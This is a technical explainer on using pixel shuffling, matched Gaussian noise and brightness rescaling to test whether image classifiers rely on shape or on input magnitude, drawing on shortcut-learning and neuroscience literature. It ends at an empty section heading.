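# Pixel-shuffling and Gaussian-noise tests of whether image classifiers use shape or input magnitude

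## What the two probes are meant to tell apart

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Its developers fit it to labelled examples and report its accuracy, the share of new pictures it labels correctly. Accuracy alone does not show which property of a picture led to the answer. Pixel shuffling and matched Gaussian noise address one narrow part of this problem by testing whether a classifier uses the shape of what is in the picture or only the overall brightness or magnitude of the input.

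Suppose a small network classifies handwritten digits with 20% accuracy. With ten equally common classes, guessing would give 10%. The network may have learned to recognise digit shapes weakly, or it may only be using the amount of ink in each image. Ones usually contain less ink than zeros, because a 1 is a single stroke and a 0 is a closed loop, so a rule based on ink alone can beat 10%.

### Norms, shape and texture

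A network receives an image as a vector, a list of numbers with one for each pixel. In *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026), for example, every network has 784 input neurons, one for each pixel of the 28 × 28 images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The usual measure of a vector's length is the Euclidean or L2 norm, ‖x‖₂ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²), which this report calls the input norm or input magnitude. The L1 norm, ‖x‖₁ = |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|, adds up the absolute values instead. If no pixel is negative, the L1 norm is the sum of the pixel values, or total ink.

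Four pixels are enough to show how the two behave. The table lists the pixels in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, with 0 for blank paper.

| Image | Total ink (L1) | Input norm (L2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 4, 0, 0) | 7 | 5 |
| (0, 3, 0, 4) | 7 | 5 |
| (7, 0, 0, 0) | 7 | 7 |
| (2, 2, 2, 1) | 7 | about 3.6 |

The second image rearranges the pixels of the first, and both norms stay the same because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The last two rows hold the same total ink as the first, but one concentrates it in a single pixel, which raises the L2 norm, and the other spreads it over four, which lowers it. The two norms tend to rise and fall together but are not interchangeable, so a tester has to say which one they suspect the classifier of using.

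Shape is the spatial arrangement of contours and parts. The four-pixel images (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) have equal ink and equal norm, but the first is a vertical stroke and the second is a horizontal one. Global shape is the arrangement over the whole object, such as the closed loop of a 0. Local shape is the arrangement within a small region, such as the corner at the top of a 7. Texture consists of local patterns whose statistics repeat across a surface, such as the weave of a cloth or the wrinkles of an elephant's skin. Cutting a square of cloth into a circle changes its shape but not its texture.

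### From scores to a prediction

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, the argmax. In the networks in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, for example, the most active output neuron determines the prediction. The argmax doesn't depend on how large the margin is, so logits of 2.1 and 2.0 give the same prediction as logits of 9 and 1. It also always returns a class, so a digit classifier that receives television static still outputs one of the ten digits.

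Two classifiers can get the same score by using different rules. Suppose the task is to tell a "column" (one vertical pair of pixels set to 1, the other pair to 0) from a "block" (all four pixels set to 1). The first classifier is a norm reader, in the loose sense that it uses only magnitude. Its logit for "column" is 3 minus the total ink (the sum of the pixel values), and its logit for "block" is the total ink minus 3. A column has ink 2, so the logits are 1 and −1 and the classifier picks "column". A block has ink 4, so the logits are reversed and it picks "block". The second classifier is a shape reader. Its logit for "column" is the difference in ink between the left and right halves, and its logit for "block" is always 1. The "column" logit is 2 for a column and 0 for a block, so this classifier also picks the right label each time. Because both are correct on every column and block,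 testing them on more of these images would not tell them apart.

### The two probes and the simple prediction

A pixel shuffle moves every pixel of an image to a random position without changing its value. This preserves total ink and input norm exactly but destroys contours. The simple prediction is that a classifier that relies on input norm will keep its answers on shuffled images, while one that relies on shape will not.

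In the toy task, the norm reader still labels every image correctly after shuffling. Two dark pixels can occupy four positions in six ways, of which only two are columns, so the shape reader labels a shuffled column correctly one time in three and otherwise calls it a block. It still labels every block correctly, because shuffling does not change a block. Its accuracy over equal numbers of both classes falls from 100% to 67%, which is above the 50% expected from guessing. In an image of 784 pixels, the chance that shuffling restores a digit is negligible. But as in the toy task, a real network that has lost its cue continues to output labels, and it may assign every image to the same class.

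The matched Gaussian input discards more of the image than the shuffled input does. The tester replaces the image with random normal values, adjusted so that chosen statistics, such as the mean, variance or norm, equal those of the original. For (3, 4, 0, 0), a noise input with the same norm might be (−1, 4, 2, −2), since 1 + 16 + 4 + 4 = 25. A classifier that uses only the L2 norm has to treat the two alike. But the absolute values of the noise input sum to 9 instead of 7, and its plain sum is 3 instead of 7, so a classifier that uses total ink may well respond differently. The rule that the noise can test therefore depends on which statistics the tester matches.

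A fall in accuracy on shuffled images counts against a pure norm rule, but it does not establish that the classifier uses shape. Shuffling destroys texture as well as shape, because texture depends on how neighbouring pixels relate. A classifier that recognises surfaces and ignores outlines will also fail on shuffled images.

The second reason is that both altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. Training adjusts a network's outputs on digits but does not directly constrain its outputs on speckle. Suppose a network estimates the amount of ink by adding up the responses of edge detectors. On ordinary digits that sum may follow the ink closely, because longer strokes have longer edges. After a shuffle, almost every inked pixel stands alone with an edge on each side, so the sum jumps and the prediction changes. The shuffling test can therefore miss a norm-like rule when the network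 measures magnitude indirectly.

### Scrambled images in vision research

Neuroscientists faced the same difficulty in studying brains well before anyone applied the test to classifiers. Malach, Reppas and colleagues (1995), in *Object-related activity revealed by functional magnetic resonance imaging in human occipital cortex*, reported a region that responds to objects. According to *The Lateral Occipital Complex shows no net response to object familiarity*, this region, the lateral occipital complex, gave a stronger signal to intact pictures of familiar objects than to scrambled, texture-like versions. Grill-Spector, Kushnir and colleagues (1998), in *A sequence of object-processing stages revealed by fMRI*, compared faces, animals and man-made objects with versions scrambled into 1,024 elements. The comparison became routine. *A problem of overlap* describes grid-scrambled objects as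 the most common control and as the standard "localizer", the short scan researchers use to find the region in each participant.

In the recent paper *The Emergence of Tuning to Global Shape Properties of Radial Frequency Patterns*, experimenters cut 225 grey-scale object pictures, each about 4 degrees of visual angle across, into 0.8-degree squares, then permuted and rotated the squares that lay within the object's outline. This control removed coherent form but preserved the object's coarse profile and the detail inside each square. A pixel shuffle is the extreme case, with squares one pixel wide that can move anywhere in the image.

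After carbon monoxide damaged the lateral occipital complex on both sides of the brain, the patient known as DF could no longer recognise objects by shape but still perceived colour and surface texture normally. This is independent evidence that the brain can process shape and texture separately, and it supports the view that the region is a shape area. However, *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces* (Echavarria, Nasr and Tootell, 2016) found that intact and scrambled pictures differ in more than shape. The study described 32 intact and 32 grid-scrambled objects by 2,457 image statistics, drew a line from the average scrambled picture to the average intact one, and ranked 300 new, unscrambled objects along it. The objects nearest the intact end had smooth surfaces and those nearest the scrambled end had textured ones, and the region responded more strongly to the smooth objects. It also responded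 more strongly to faces without freckles than to otherwise identical faces with them. Part of the classic difference in the region's response to intact and scrambled pictures may therefore reflect surface texture.

*The effect of progressive image scrambling on neuronal responses*, a study of pigeon vision, adds that cutting up a picture creates new local edges, which introduce fine detail (high spatial frequencies) that the original lacked. Neurons might therefore respond more weakly to scrambled pictures because the shape is lost or because the input to earlier stages of processing has changed. The edge-counting network described above has a simpler version of the same problem.

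Phase scrambling was meant to be a gentler control. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns, each with a strength and a position, or phase, and the method keeps the strengths but randomises the phases. In *Category-selective patterns of neural response in the ventral visual pathway*, Coggan, Liu and colleagues (2016) scrambled pictures of bottles, chairs, faces, houses and shoes, either over the whole image or separately within each cell of an 8 × 8 grid. People correctly named 98.4% of the intact pictures, 6.9% of the locally scrambled ones and 0.8% of the globally scrambled ones. Yet brain scans still showed responses that differed by category. The pattern of similarities among the five categories correlated at 0.88 between intact and locally scrambled pictures, and at 0.53 between intact and globally scrambled ones, although under global scrambling only bottles stood out reliably when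 each category was tested separately. Neither kind of scrambled picture accounted for all of the explainable response to intact ones. Tests of classifiers also need controls, because image statistics can carry information about category even when people can rarely name the object.

No scrambling method in this literature removes shape and leaves everything else unchanged. Randomising phases only partly may remove too little. In *Phase noise and the classification of natural images* (2006), people who had to detect animals in briefly shown scenes were still 75% correct when the noise shifted phases by up to 120 degrees either way, out of a possible 180. Full phase scrambling may remove too much. *The extraction of natural scene gist in visual crowding* repeats the objection that it can distort the basic visual properties of a scene. The experiment in that paper also used pictures scrambled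 by a diffeomorphic transform, a smooth warping of the image that Stojanoski and Cusack (2013) had proposed in *Time to wave goodbye to phase scrambling* for making unrecognisable controls.

### Good scores and intended solutions

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network might learn by which images they work on. Some rules work only on the training images. Others also work on new images drawn from the same distribution, as in an ordinary test set (an i.i.d. test set, for "independent and identically distributed"). Only some of these still work when the test images differ systematically from the training images (out-of-distribution, or o.o.d., data). The intended solution, the rule the designers had in mind, works in all three cases, while a shortcut works on the training images and the i.i.d. test set but fails on o.o.d.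 data.

In an illustration by Geirhos and colleagues, a network must separate stars from moons. In the training images, stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Three rules work equally well on the ordinary test set: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The last is an ink rule, and it would fail on a test set with randomised object sizes. The small fully connected network they trained had learned location, and its performance fell to chance when they moved the objects.

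This example also exposes a gap in the shuffling test. Shuffling scatters an object's pixels across the frame, which destroys its location as well as its shape. The star-and-moon network would fail on shuffled images, so a tester who took failure as evidence of shape use would wrongly conclude that the network used shape. On photographs, a tester is more likely to mistake the use of texture for the use of shape. Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks label a picture of a cat covered in elephant skin as an elephant.

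Later definitions keep the core of this account. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) describe shortcuts as spurious rules that hold within the training distribution but fail to generalise to real-world scenarios. A rule that classifies digits by their amount of ink fits this description. It works while everyone writes with the same pen, but fails when a thick marker gives a 1 as much ink as a thin-lined 0. The description does not specify which changes in conditions count, and in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) observe that the field still has no unified formal definition. They distinguish definitions based on failure under distribution shift, a non-causal link between cue and label, and fragility under adversarial attack (tiny input changes chosen to cause errors).

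Whether ink counts as spurious depends on the definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns programs that choose an algorithm for a given task, splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part adds information about the target beyond what the core part supplies, but in deployment it adds none. By this definition, ink in clean digit images would not be spurious even if a network relied on it entirely, because the full shape of a digit already determines its label and ink adds no information even in training.

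Li and colleagues avoid this by defining a shortcut relative to a particular model, using pairs of images. In their example, the two classes are digits below 5 and digits from 5 up, and colour is the rival cue. Ink can replace colour if the images are sorted into light and heavy. The first rate is how often the model gives the same answer to two images that agree in ink but differ in class. The second is how often it gives different answers to two images that agree in class but differ in ink. The shortcut bias is the average of these two rates. A model that uses only ink scores 1, and one that always identifies the class correctly scores 0. A model that gives every image the same answer scores 1 on the first rate and 0 on the second, so its bias is one half. A model that guesses between two equally likely classes also scores one half on average. A middling score can therefore come from partial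 reliance on ink or from not using the image at all, and only the list of predictions can separate these cases.

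## Measuring how well input magnitude alone predicts the class

Before altering any images, a tester can compare a classifier's accuracy with the norm-only baseline, which is the accuracy of the best rule for predicting the class from input magnitude alone. No classifier that uses only magnitude can beat this baseline. If a digit network scores 20% and the baseline is 22%, magnitude could account for the whole score. If the network scores 95%, magnitude alone cannot account for it, although the network may still use magnitude as one cue among several.

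### Fitting a classifier on one number

Suppose a test set holds 100 images each of the digits 1, 7 and 0, and the tester sorts them into three bands by total ink.

| Total ink | Ones | Sevens | Zeros | Best guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 70 | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Medium | 25 | 50 | 25 | 7 |
| Heavy | 5 | 20 | 70 | 0 |

The best guess for each band is its most common digit. This rule labels 70 + 50 + 70 = 190 of the 300 images correctly, or 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing. In general, the baseline accuracy is Σₛ max_c P(c, s), where s ranges over the possible amounts of ink, c ranges over the classes, and P(c, s) is the probability that an image has class c and amount of ink s.

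On real data, the tester computes the input norm and total ink of every training and test image, using the pixel values that reach the network after any preprocessing. The tester then fits a simple classifier to each number on the training images, for example by binning as above, and measures its accuracy on the test images. Wide bins mix classes that narrower bins could separate, but very narrow bins hold too few images to show which class is most common. A fitted rule is usually slightly less accurate than the best possible one, so a network that beats it by one or two percentage points may still be using magnitude alone.

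The tester should also report the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true class receives each predicted label. In the invented example, the ink rule labels 30 of the sevens as ones and 20 as zeros, but only 5 of the ones as zeros. A network that relies on the amount of ink should make similar mistakes. If a network has the same accuracy but never labels a seven as a zero, it is probably using something other than ink.

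The accuracy expected from guessing depends on the test set. *BHDD* (2026), which introduces a collection of Burmese handwritten digits, describes a training set with 6,000 images per class and a test set whose classes range from 389 images (for the digit 9) to 6,856 (for the digit 0). Labelling all 27,561 test images "0" would give an accuracy of 24.9%. The 0 also has the highest mean pixel intensity, 26.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, while the 2 has the lowest, 12.5. A rule that labels high-intensity images "0" would therefore score better on this test set than on a balanced one. Averaging the ten per-class accuracies corrects for the imbalance.

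### Baselines on digits and photographs

Michael Nielsen measured a baseline of this kind for MNIST in *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. His program computes the average darkness of each digit in the training data, then assigns a new image to the digit whose average is closest to the image's own darkness. It labelled 22.25% of the 10,000 test images correctly. A support vector machine, a standard learning algorithm that takes every pixel value as input, labelled 94.35% correctly with its default settings.

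In the same chapter, Nielsen trained a network with 100 hidden neurons using a learning rate (the size of each training step) that was deliberately far too small. Its accuracy rose from 11.39% after the first pass through the training data to 21.42% after the thirtieth. That is about twice the rate for guessing, but a rule that uses only darkness does slightly better, so we can't tell from the accuracy alone whether the network had learned anything about shape. With a suitable learning rate, a network of the same size reached 96.59%.

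A classifier that beats the baseline may still not be using shape. Nielsen remarks that other simple ideas easily reach 20% to 50% accuracy on MNIST. The number of inked pixels in the top half of the image, for instance, differs from total ink but captures little of the digit's shape.

The confusion matrix can help in this range. *MNIST Digit Recognition* (2016), a blog post that plots the average intensity of each digit, finds that intensity is useful for identifying ones and not much else. A network that relies on intensity should therefore get many of its correct answers on ones and do poorly on digits of middling intensity.

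Photographs have colour, so the equivalent baseline uses three numbers, the mean red, green and blue values. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) applied it to the task of identifying which of three large image collections, YFCC, CC or DataComp, a photograph came from. A classifier trained on flat patches of each photograph's mean colour reached 48.5% accuracy, against 33.3% for guessing. Performance varied by dataset, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. According to the confusion matrix, the classifier identified YFCC well but often confused CC with DataComp.

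### How a network can measure magnitude

A high baseline shows that magnitude carries information about the class. Whether a network can use that information depends on its architecture. Total ink is a linear function of the pixels, so a single neuron can compute it by giving every pixel a weight of 1.

The input norm is harder to compute. An image x and its negative −x have the same norm, but a weighted sum gives them opposite values, so no weighted sum can equal the norm. The network needs a nonlinearity, usually a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Two ReLUs give an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). If a layer has many neurons whose weights w are independent standard normal values, the average of |w · x| approaches √(2/π)‖x‖₂, or about 0.8 times the input norm, so even a layer with random weights provides a usable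 estimate of the norm.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task in which the norm is the only cue. Each input is a vector of 500 numbers with a random direction and a norm of either 1.0 or 1.3, and the network has to classify the input by its norm. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 50 million inputs, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

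The network still did not classify perfectly by norm. Gilmer and colleagues searched for errors by moving an input step by step in whatever direction most increased the network's error, while holding the input's norm fixed. They found misclassified inputs at an average distance of 0.18 from random points of norm 1.0, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The network also confidently assigned some inputs with norms above 2 to the class with the smaller norm.

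A simpler network in the same study shows how this can happen. It squares each hidden neuron's weighted sum, adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a learned number and adds a constant. If each hidden neuron squares a different pixel, the total is ‖x‖₂² and the constant sets the threshold between the two classes. After a rotation of the axes, any such network has the score α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1, where z is the rotated input and a positive score is a prediction of norm 1.3. The network classifies every input correctly only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1.

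A two-dimensional example shows the effect of a bad α. With α₁ = 1.2 and α₂ = 0.4, the input (1, 0) scores 0.2 and gets the wrong label, while (0.71, 0.71), which has almost the same norm, scores about −0.2 and gets the right one. In 500 dimensions, a random input spreads over all the axes, so the errors average out. When Gilmer and colleagues limited training to a million examples, 325 of the 500 coefficients ended up outside the permitted range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random inputs. With the larger training run, all 500 coefficients fell within the range.

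Digits cover a far narrower range of directions than these random inputs, so training on them constrains the coefficients less. A network that estimates the norm accurately on digits may therefore estimate it poorly on altered inputs, just as the edge-counting network wrongly estimated the amount of ink in shuffled digits.

### Biases and brightness thresholds

A network that measures magnitude must also compare it with a reference value. In most networks this comparison depends on biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums regardless of the input. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how networks behave without biases.

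If a ReLU network f has no biases, multiplying its input by a positive number a multiplies all its class scores by a, so f(ax) = a·f(x). The first layer computes W(ax) = aWx, and ReLU preserves the factor because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) when a is positive. Pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their maximum or average, also preserves it. The same holds in every later layer, so the order of the class scores doesn't change. The predicted class, which is the argmax of the scores, therefore stays the same, although the network's confidence in it may change.

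A single bias can make a network's label depend on an image's brightness. Let T be the total ink, and suppose a network scores "one" as 2T + 30 and "zero" as 3T. It then labels images "one" when T is below 30 and "zero" when T is above 30. An image with 40 ink scores 110 for "one" and 120 for "zero", so the network labels it "zero". Halving the brightness reduces the ink to 20 and the scores to 70 and 60, which changes the label to "one". Without the bias of 30, "zero" would have the higher score for any positive amount of ink.

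The argument covers changes in brightness, which multiply every pixel by the same factor, but not changes in the number of inked pixels. If k pixels have the value v and the rest are 0, the total ink is kv and the norm is v√k, so their ratio is √k whatever the brightness. A bias-free network could approximate the rule "label the image 'zero' if its total ink exceeds 10 times its norm", which is the same as labeling it "zero" if more than 100 pixels have ink. Such a network would pass any test that only brightens or darkens the image, and shuffling the pixels wouldn't change the label its rule gives. This gap matters for digits because ones and zeros differ mainly in how much of the page they cover.

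### What preprocessing changes

Most networks receive preprocessed pixels, and some common preprocessing steps restore a brightness threshold that the design seemed to exclude. For example, subtracting the average training image m from each input x makes the first layer compute W(x − m) = Wx − Wm, where −Wm acts as a bias on the raw image. Subtraction can also reverse the order of the norms. If every pixel of m is 1, the blank four-pixel image (0, 0, 0, 0) becomes (−1, −1, −1, −1), with norm 2, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), with norm 0. The tester should therefore compute the baseline on both the raw and the preprocessed values.

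Subtracting each image's own mean sets the sum of its pixels to zero, which removes total ink as a cue, but the norm still grows with contrast.

During training, batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean μ from each neuron's summed input z, divides by the batch standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. At test time, it uses fixed running averages from training for μ and σ, as *On the effect of normalization layers on Differentially Private training* (2020) explains. The operation is then (γ/σ)z + (β − γμ/σ), which multiplies z by a constant and adds a bias. A network with batch normalisation can therefore have a brightness threshold even if its other layers have no biases.

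Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) noted in *Layer Normalization* that batch normalisation cancels a factor applied to the whole dataset, but not one applied to a single image. If a tester darkens a whole batch and leaves the network in training mode, the layer will compute its statistics from the dark batch and undo the darkening. The network will then appear insensitive to brightness, even though it is sensitive to it in normal use.

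Layer normalisation, which Ba and colleagues proposed as an alternative, computes the mean and standard deviation over all the neurons in a layer, separately for each image. If an image is multiplied by a factor, the summed inputs, their mean and their standard deviation are multiplied by the same factor, so it cancels. This requires that no bias is added before the normalisation. Biases added afterwards don't affect this, because the normalised values no longer depend on the factor.

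Per-image standardisation applies a similar idea to the input itself. The function *tf.image.per_image_standardization*, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, subtracts the image's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The result has mean 0 and variance 1, so the squares of its N values add up to N and its norm is √N, which is 28 for a 28 × 28 greyscale image. Nearly uniform images are an exception, because the function never divides by less than 1/√N. All other images of the same size have the same norm and pixel sum after standardisation, so neither can predict their class.

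Standardisation also leaves information about the number of inked pixels in the image. In a black-and-white image with 10% of its pixels inked, standardisation gives the ink a value of 3 and the background about −0.33. With 20% inked, the values are 2 and −0.5. A network could therefore work out the percentage of inked pixels from the background value in one corner. Standardisation prevents a network from using a rule based on the norm, but not every rule based on the amount of ink.

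### The rescaling test

Multiplying each image by a range of factors directly tests whether a network uses brightness. The tester keeps the model frozen and plots the share of images given each label at each factor. The multiplication should come before preprocessing because it represents a change in the image itself. For factors above 1, the tester must decide whether to clip pixels that exceed the maximum. Clipping sets all of those pixels to the same value, so the image no longer changes by a single factor.

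If a network relies on total ink, lightening the images should change their labels in a predictable order. As the zeros in the invented example get lighter, the network should classify them as sevens and then as ones. In the baseline data for *BHDD*, scaling the average 0 by 0.47 gives it the same mean intensity as the average 2. By that point, many zeros should have lost their label if the network relies on ink, but most should keep it if the network relies on shape.

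Geng and colleagues ran a darkening version with factors from 1 down to 0.0001. They trained each network both with and without biases. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet contain photographs, and the ResNets are deep convolutional networks.

| Dataset and network | Factor 1 | Factor 0.25 | Factor 0.1 | Factor 0.01 | No biases, any factor |
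| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, fully connected | 88.12 | 87.07 | 79.52 | 16.34 | 88.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 89.10 | 67.10 | 24.16 | 10.00 | 89.02 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 67.62 | 19.86 | 4.16 | 1.01 | 67.33 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 75.37 | 66.72 | 47.27 | 0.21 | 73.82 |

The last column confirms the derivation and shows how little these tasks depend on absolute brightness. Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 1.55 points on ImageNet and by almost nothing on the other datasets.

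The MNIST row shows why a drop in accuracy on dimmed images is weak evidence of a magnitude shortcut. That network's 88% accuracy was far above Nielsen's 22%, so it cannot have relied on ink alone, yet its accuracy collapsed once the images were dimmed enough. The dimming factor at which accuracy collapses is more informative. At a quarter of their brightness, most digits have less ink than an ordinary 1, so a rule based on ink would have called nearly all of them a 1, but the network lost about one percentage point. Its accuracy held up under the changes in ink that separate one digit from another and collapsed only on images much fainter than any in its training set.

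At very small factors, every image approaches the same blank input, and the biases alone determine the class. Geng and colleagues found that standard networks favour particular classes on an all-black image, the vision transformer (ViT) strongly and EfficientNet less so, whereas a bias-free network gives all classes equal scores. The 10.00% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is what a network would score by giving every image the same label, since the dataset's ten classes are equally common. Accuracy alone cannot confirm that this happened, so the tester should plot the predictions.

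Training on darkened images brought the networks with biases close to the bias-free networks for factors from 0.25 to 0.01, but they still did poorly at 0.001 and below. A flat curve may therefore reflect either the architecture or the training data. It also doesn't show whether the network relies on the number of inked pixels, which the tester can vary by thickening or thinning the strokes.

### A task that depends on grey level

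In the examples so far, intensity was a possible shortcut. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy (2023) made it the intended cue in *How do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?*, as experiments with planted cues do. Each of their 128 × 128 greyscale images contains one circle of uniform grey on a black background, overlaid with 50 to 70 small squares of random grey. The class depends only on the circle's grey level, but the classes do not run in order from dark to light. Class 0 covers 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240, while a circle between 30 and 60 belongs to class 1 and one between 180 and 210 to class 2.

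They trained two convolutional networks, each with four convolutional layers, on 250,000 of these images. The larger one reached 98.2% on the test set and the smaller one 91.7%, against a base rate of 35.3%. On a version of the task with permuted pixels, the larger network scored 97.6% and the smaller one 84.5%.

Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy conclude from the smaller network's drop in accuracy that it relies on shape as well as intensity. The permuted images contain no circle, but the pixels that formed it still share one grey level, which a network can detect wherever they lie. The smaller network's 84.5% accuracy shows that this is enough for most of the task, since it preserves 87% of the network's margin over the base rate. The network loses the other 7.2 points because the scattered pixels are harder to separate from the squares than an intact circle is. The larger network lost only 0.6 points,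 so the size of the drop depends on the network's capacity as well as on the cue.

Every image contains a circle, so shape doesn't distinguish the classes and only helps the network find the pixels that matter. The scores on permuted images come from networks trained on permuted images, so they show how well a network can do without the spatial arrangement, but not whether the network trained on intact images uses it. If that network were frozen and tested on permuted images, its accuracy might fall much further.

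The visualizations provide more direct evidence about the networks trained on intact images. Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy adapted a method that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the output. On many test images, it highlighted the circle's interior as well as its edge. They also plotted the average activity of individual channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across the image) against the circle's grey level. In an intermediate layer of the smaller network, each channel responded to a particular range of greys.

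A baseline fitted to total ink would probably have missed this cue. The radius varies from 16 to 42 pixels, so a circle of grey 50 and radius 40 has the same ink as one of grey 200 and radius 20, but the first is in class 1 and the second in class 2. The choice of classifier matters even when the baseline uses grey level. The three ranges of class 0 have an average grey level of about 125, so a nearest-average rule like Nielsen's would tend to misclassify the darkest and lightest circles in that class. A rule with narrow bins would classify almost every image correctly.

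## Making and using pixel-shuffled images

To shuffle an image, a tester writes its N pixels as a single list and draws a random permutation π, a reordering of the numbers 1 to N. Position i of the shuffled image y receives the pixel from position π(i) of the original x, so yᵢ = x_π(i). All N! orderings should be equally likely. The Fisher–Yates method achieves this by swapping the last pixel with one chosen at random from the whole list (possibly itself), then swapping the next-to-last with one chosen at random from the first N − 1, and so on.

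Ready-made functions can also shuffle pixels, but some do so only partially. In Python's NumPy library, for example, the shuffle function reorders only the rows of a two-dimensional array, so the pixels within each row stay in order. Flattening the image first avoids this, and looking at a few of the results will show whether the shuffle worked.

### What a permutation preserves and destroys

A shuffle preserves the histogram, which records how many pixels have each value. It therefore preserves all order-free statistics, which are those that don't depend on where the pixels are. These include the mean, the variance, the maximum and every Lp norm, ‖x‖ₚ = (|x₁|ᵖ + … + |x_N|ᵖ)^(1/p). Testers can check the code by confirming that the sorted pixel values are the same before and after the shuffle.

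Shuffling removes the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which have similar values in most pictures. After a random shuffle of N pixels, the expected correlation between any two positions is −1/(N − 1), or about −0.001 for a 784-pixel digit.

Shuffling an image's pixels increases the number of edges, where an inked pixel touches a blank one. A solid bar 20 pixels tall and 4 wide, in the middle of a blank 28 × 28 image, has 48 edges. After a shuffle, the image has about 277 on average. The edge-counting network described earlier would therefore register almost six times as much ink, although the amount of ink is the same.

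Shuffling also changes the power spectrum, which gives the strength of each striped wave pattern in the image. It preserves the total power, which depends only on the sum of the squared pixel values, and the zero-frequency power, which depends only on the mean. On average, it spreads the remaining power evenly over all other frequencies. Ordinary pictures have most of their power in broad, low-frequency patterns, so shuffling moves much of it into fine detail. Phase scrambling, by contrast, keeps the power spectrum and usually changes the histogram.

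As in the star-and-moon example, shuffling also removes location, so ink that normally sits near the centre of an MNIST image can land anywhere.

### Choices in building the control

Pixels can be shuffled with one fixed permutation for every image or a fresh permutation for each. Fresh permutations are usually better for testing a frozen model. Because digits occupy the centre of the image, a fixed permutation scatters their ink over much the same positions each time, so the result depends on which weights apply to those positions. Fresh permutations average out this dependence. A tester who uses a fixed permutation should repeat the test with several others.

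Shuffling a colour image can move each pixel's red, green and blue values together or separately. Suppose half of an image is pure red and half is pure blue. Moving the values together produces red and blue speckle, while shuffling each channel separately produces, on average, equal amounts of red, blue, magenta and black. Both methods preserve the input norm and the histogram of each channel, but only the first preserves the colours. Separate shuffling can therefore make a classifier fail because it relies on colour, even if it ignores shape.

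The order of shuffling and preprocessing matters only for some kinds of preprocessing. Subtracting one constant from every pixel and dividing by another gives the same result before or after a shuffle. So does per-image standardisation, because an image's mean and standard deviation don't depend on the order of its pixels. Subtracting an average training image can give a different result, because the amount subtracted varies by position. Suppose the average image is (2, 2, 0, 0) and the test image is (3, 3, 0, 0). The network normally receives (1, 1, 0, 0), with norm 1.4. If the tester shuffles the raw image to (0, 0, 3, 3), the network receives (−2, −2, 3, 3), with norm 5.1. A network that relies on input norm could then change its answer, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it doesn't rely on the norm. To avoid this, the tester should shuffle the image after preprocessing.

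Resizing should always come before shuffling. Averaging 2 × 2 blocks of an ordinary picture barely changes the contrast, because the four pixels in a block are usually similar. In a shuffled picture, the pixels in a block are unrelated, so averaging reduces the variance to about a quarter and makes the image greyer.

Testing several shuffles of each image is more informative than testing one. A model that uses only statistics that don't depend on pixel order must give the same logits, apart from rounding error, for the original image and every shuffle of it. The tester can record how much the logits vary and how often the predicted class changes. Stable labels are informative only if they differ between images, because a model that gives every image the same label would also produce stable labels.

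Shuffling the same images more times reduces the error in measured accuracy less than testing the same number of new images. With n images and k shuffles of each, the variance of the measured accuracy is (B + W/k)/n, where B is the variance between images in the probability of a correct answer and W is the average variance between shuffles of one image. Raising k reduces only the W term. Ten shuffles of 1,000 images are therefore not equivalent to 10,000 independent trials, and error bars should reflect the number of images.

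### Frozen and retrained models

A tester can show shuffled images to a frozen model or, as Kaunismaa and Guerzhoy did, train a new model on them. The two experiments test different things.

| | One fixed permutation | Fresh permutations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen model | Does the model keep its answers under this rearrangement? | Does the model depend on how the pixels are arranged? |
| Retrained model | How well can this type of network learn when neighbouring pixels are no longer together? | How well do the pixel values predict the class without their positions? |

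Suppose a network trained on intact digits scores 97% on them but only 10% on freshly shuffled digits. A new network of the same design, trained on freshly shuffled digits, scores 25%. The 25% shows only that pixel values alone carry enough information for that accuracy. The original network's 10% gives no sign that it used this information. Someone who ran only the retraining test might wrongly attribute part of the original 97% to brightness.

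A network retrained on images that were all shuffled in the same way may score well by learning a different rule, so a good score doesn't show that the original network ignored shape.

### Retraining under a fixed permutation

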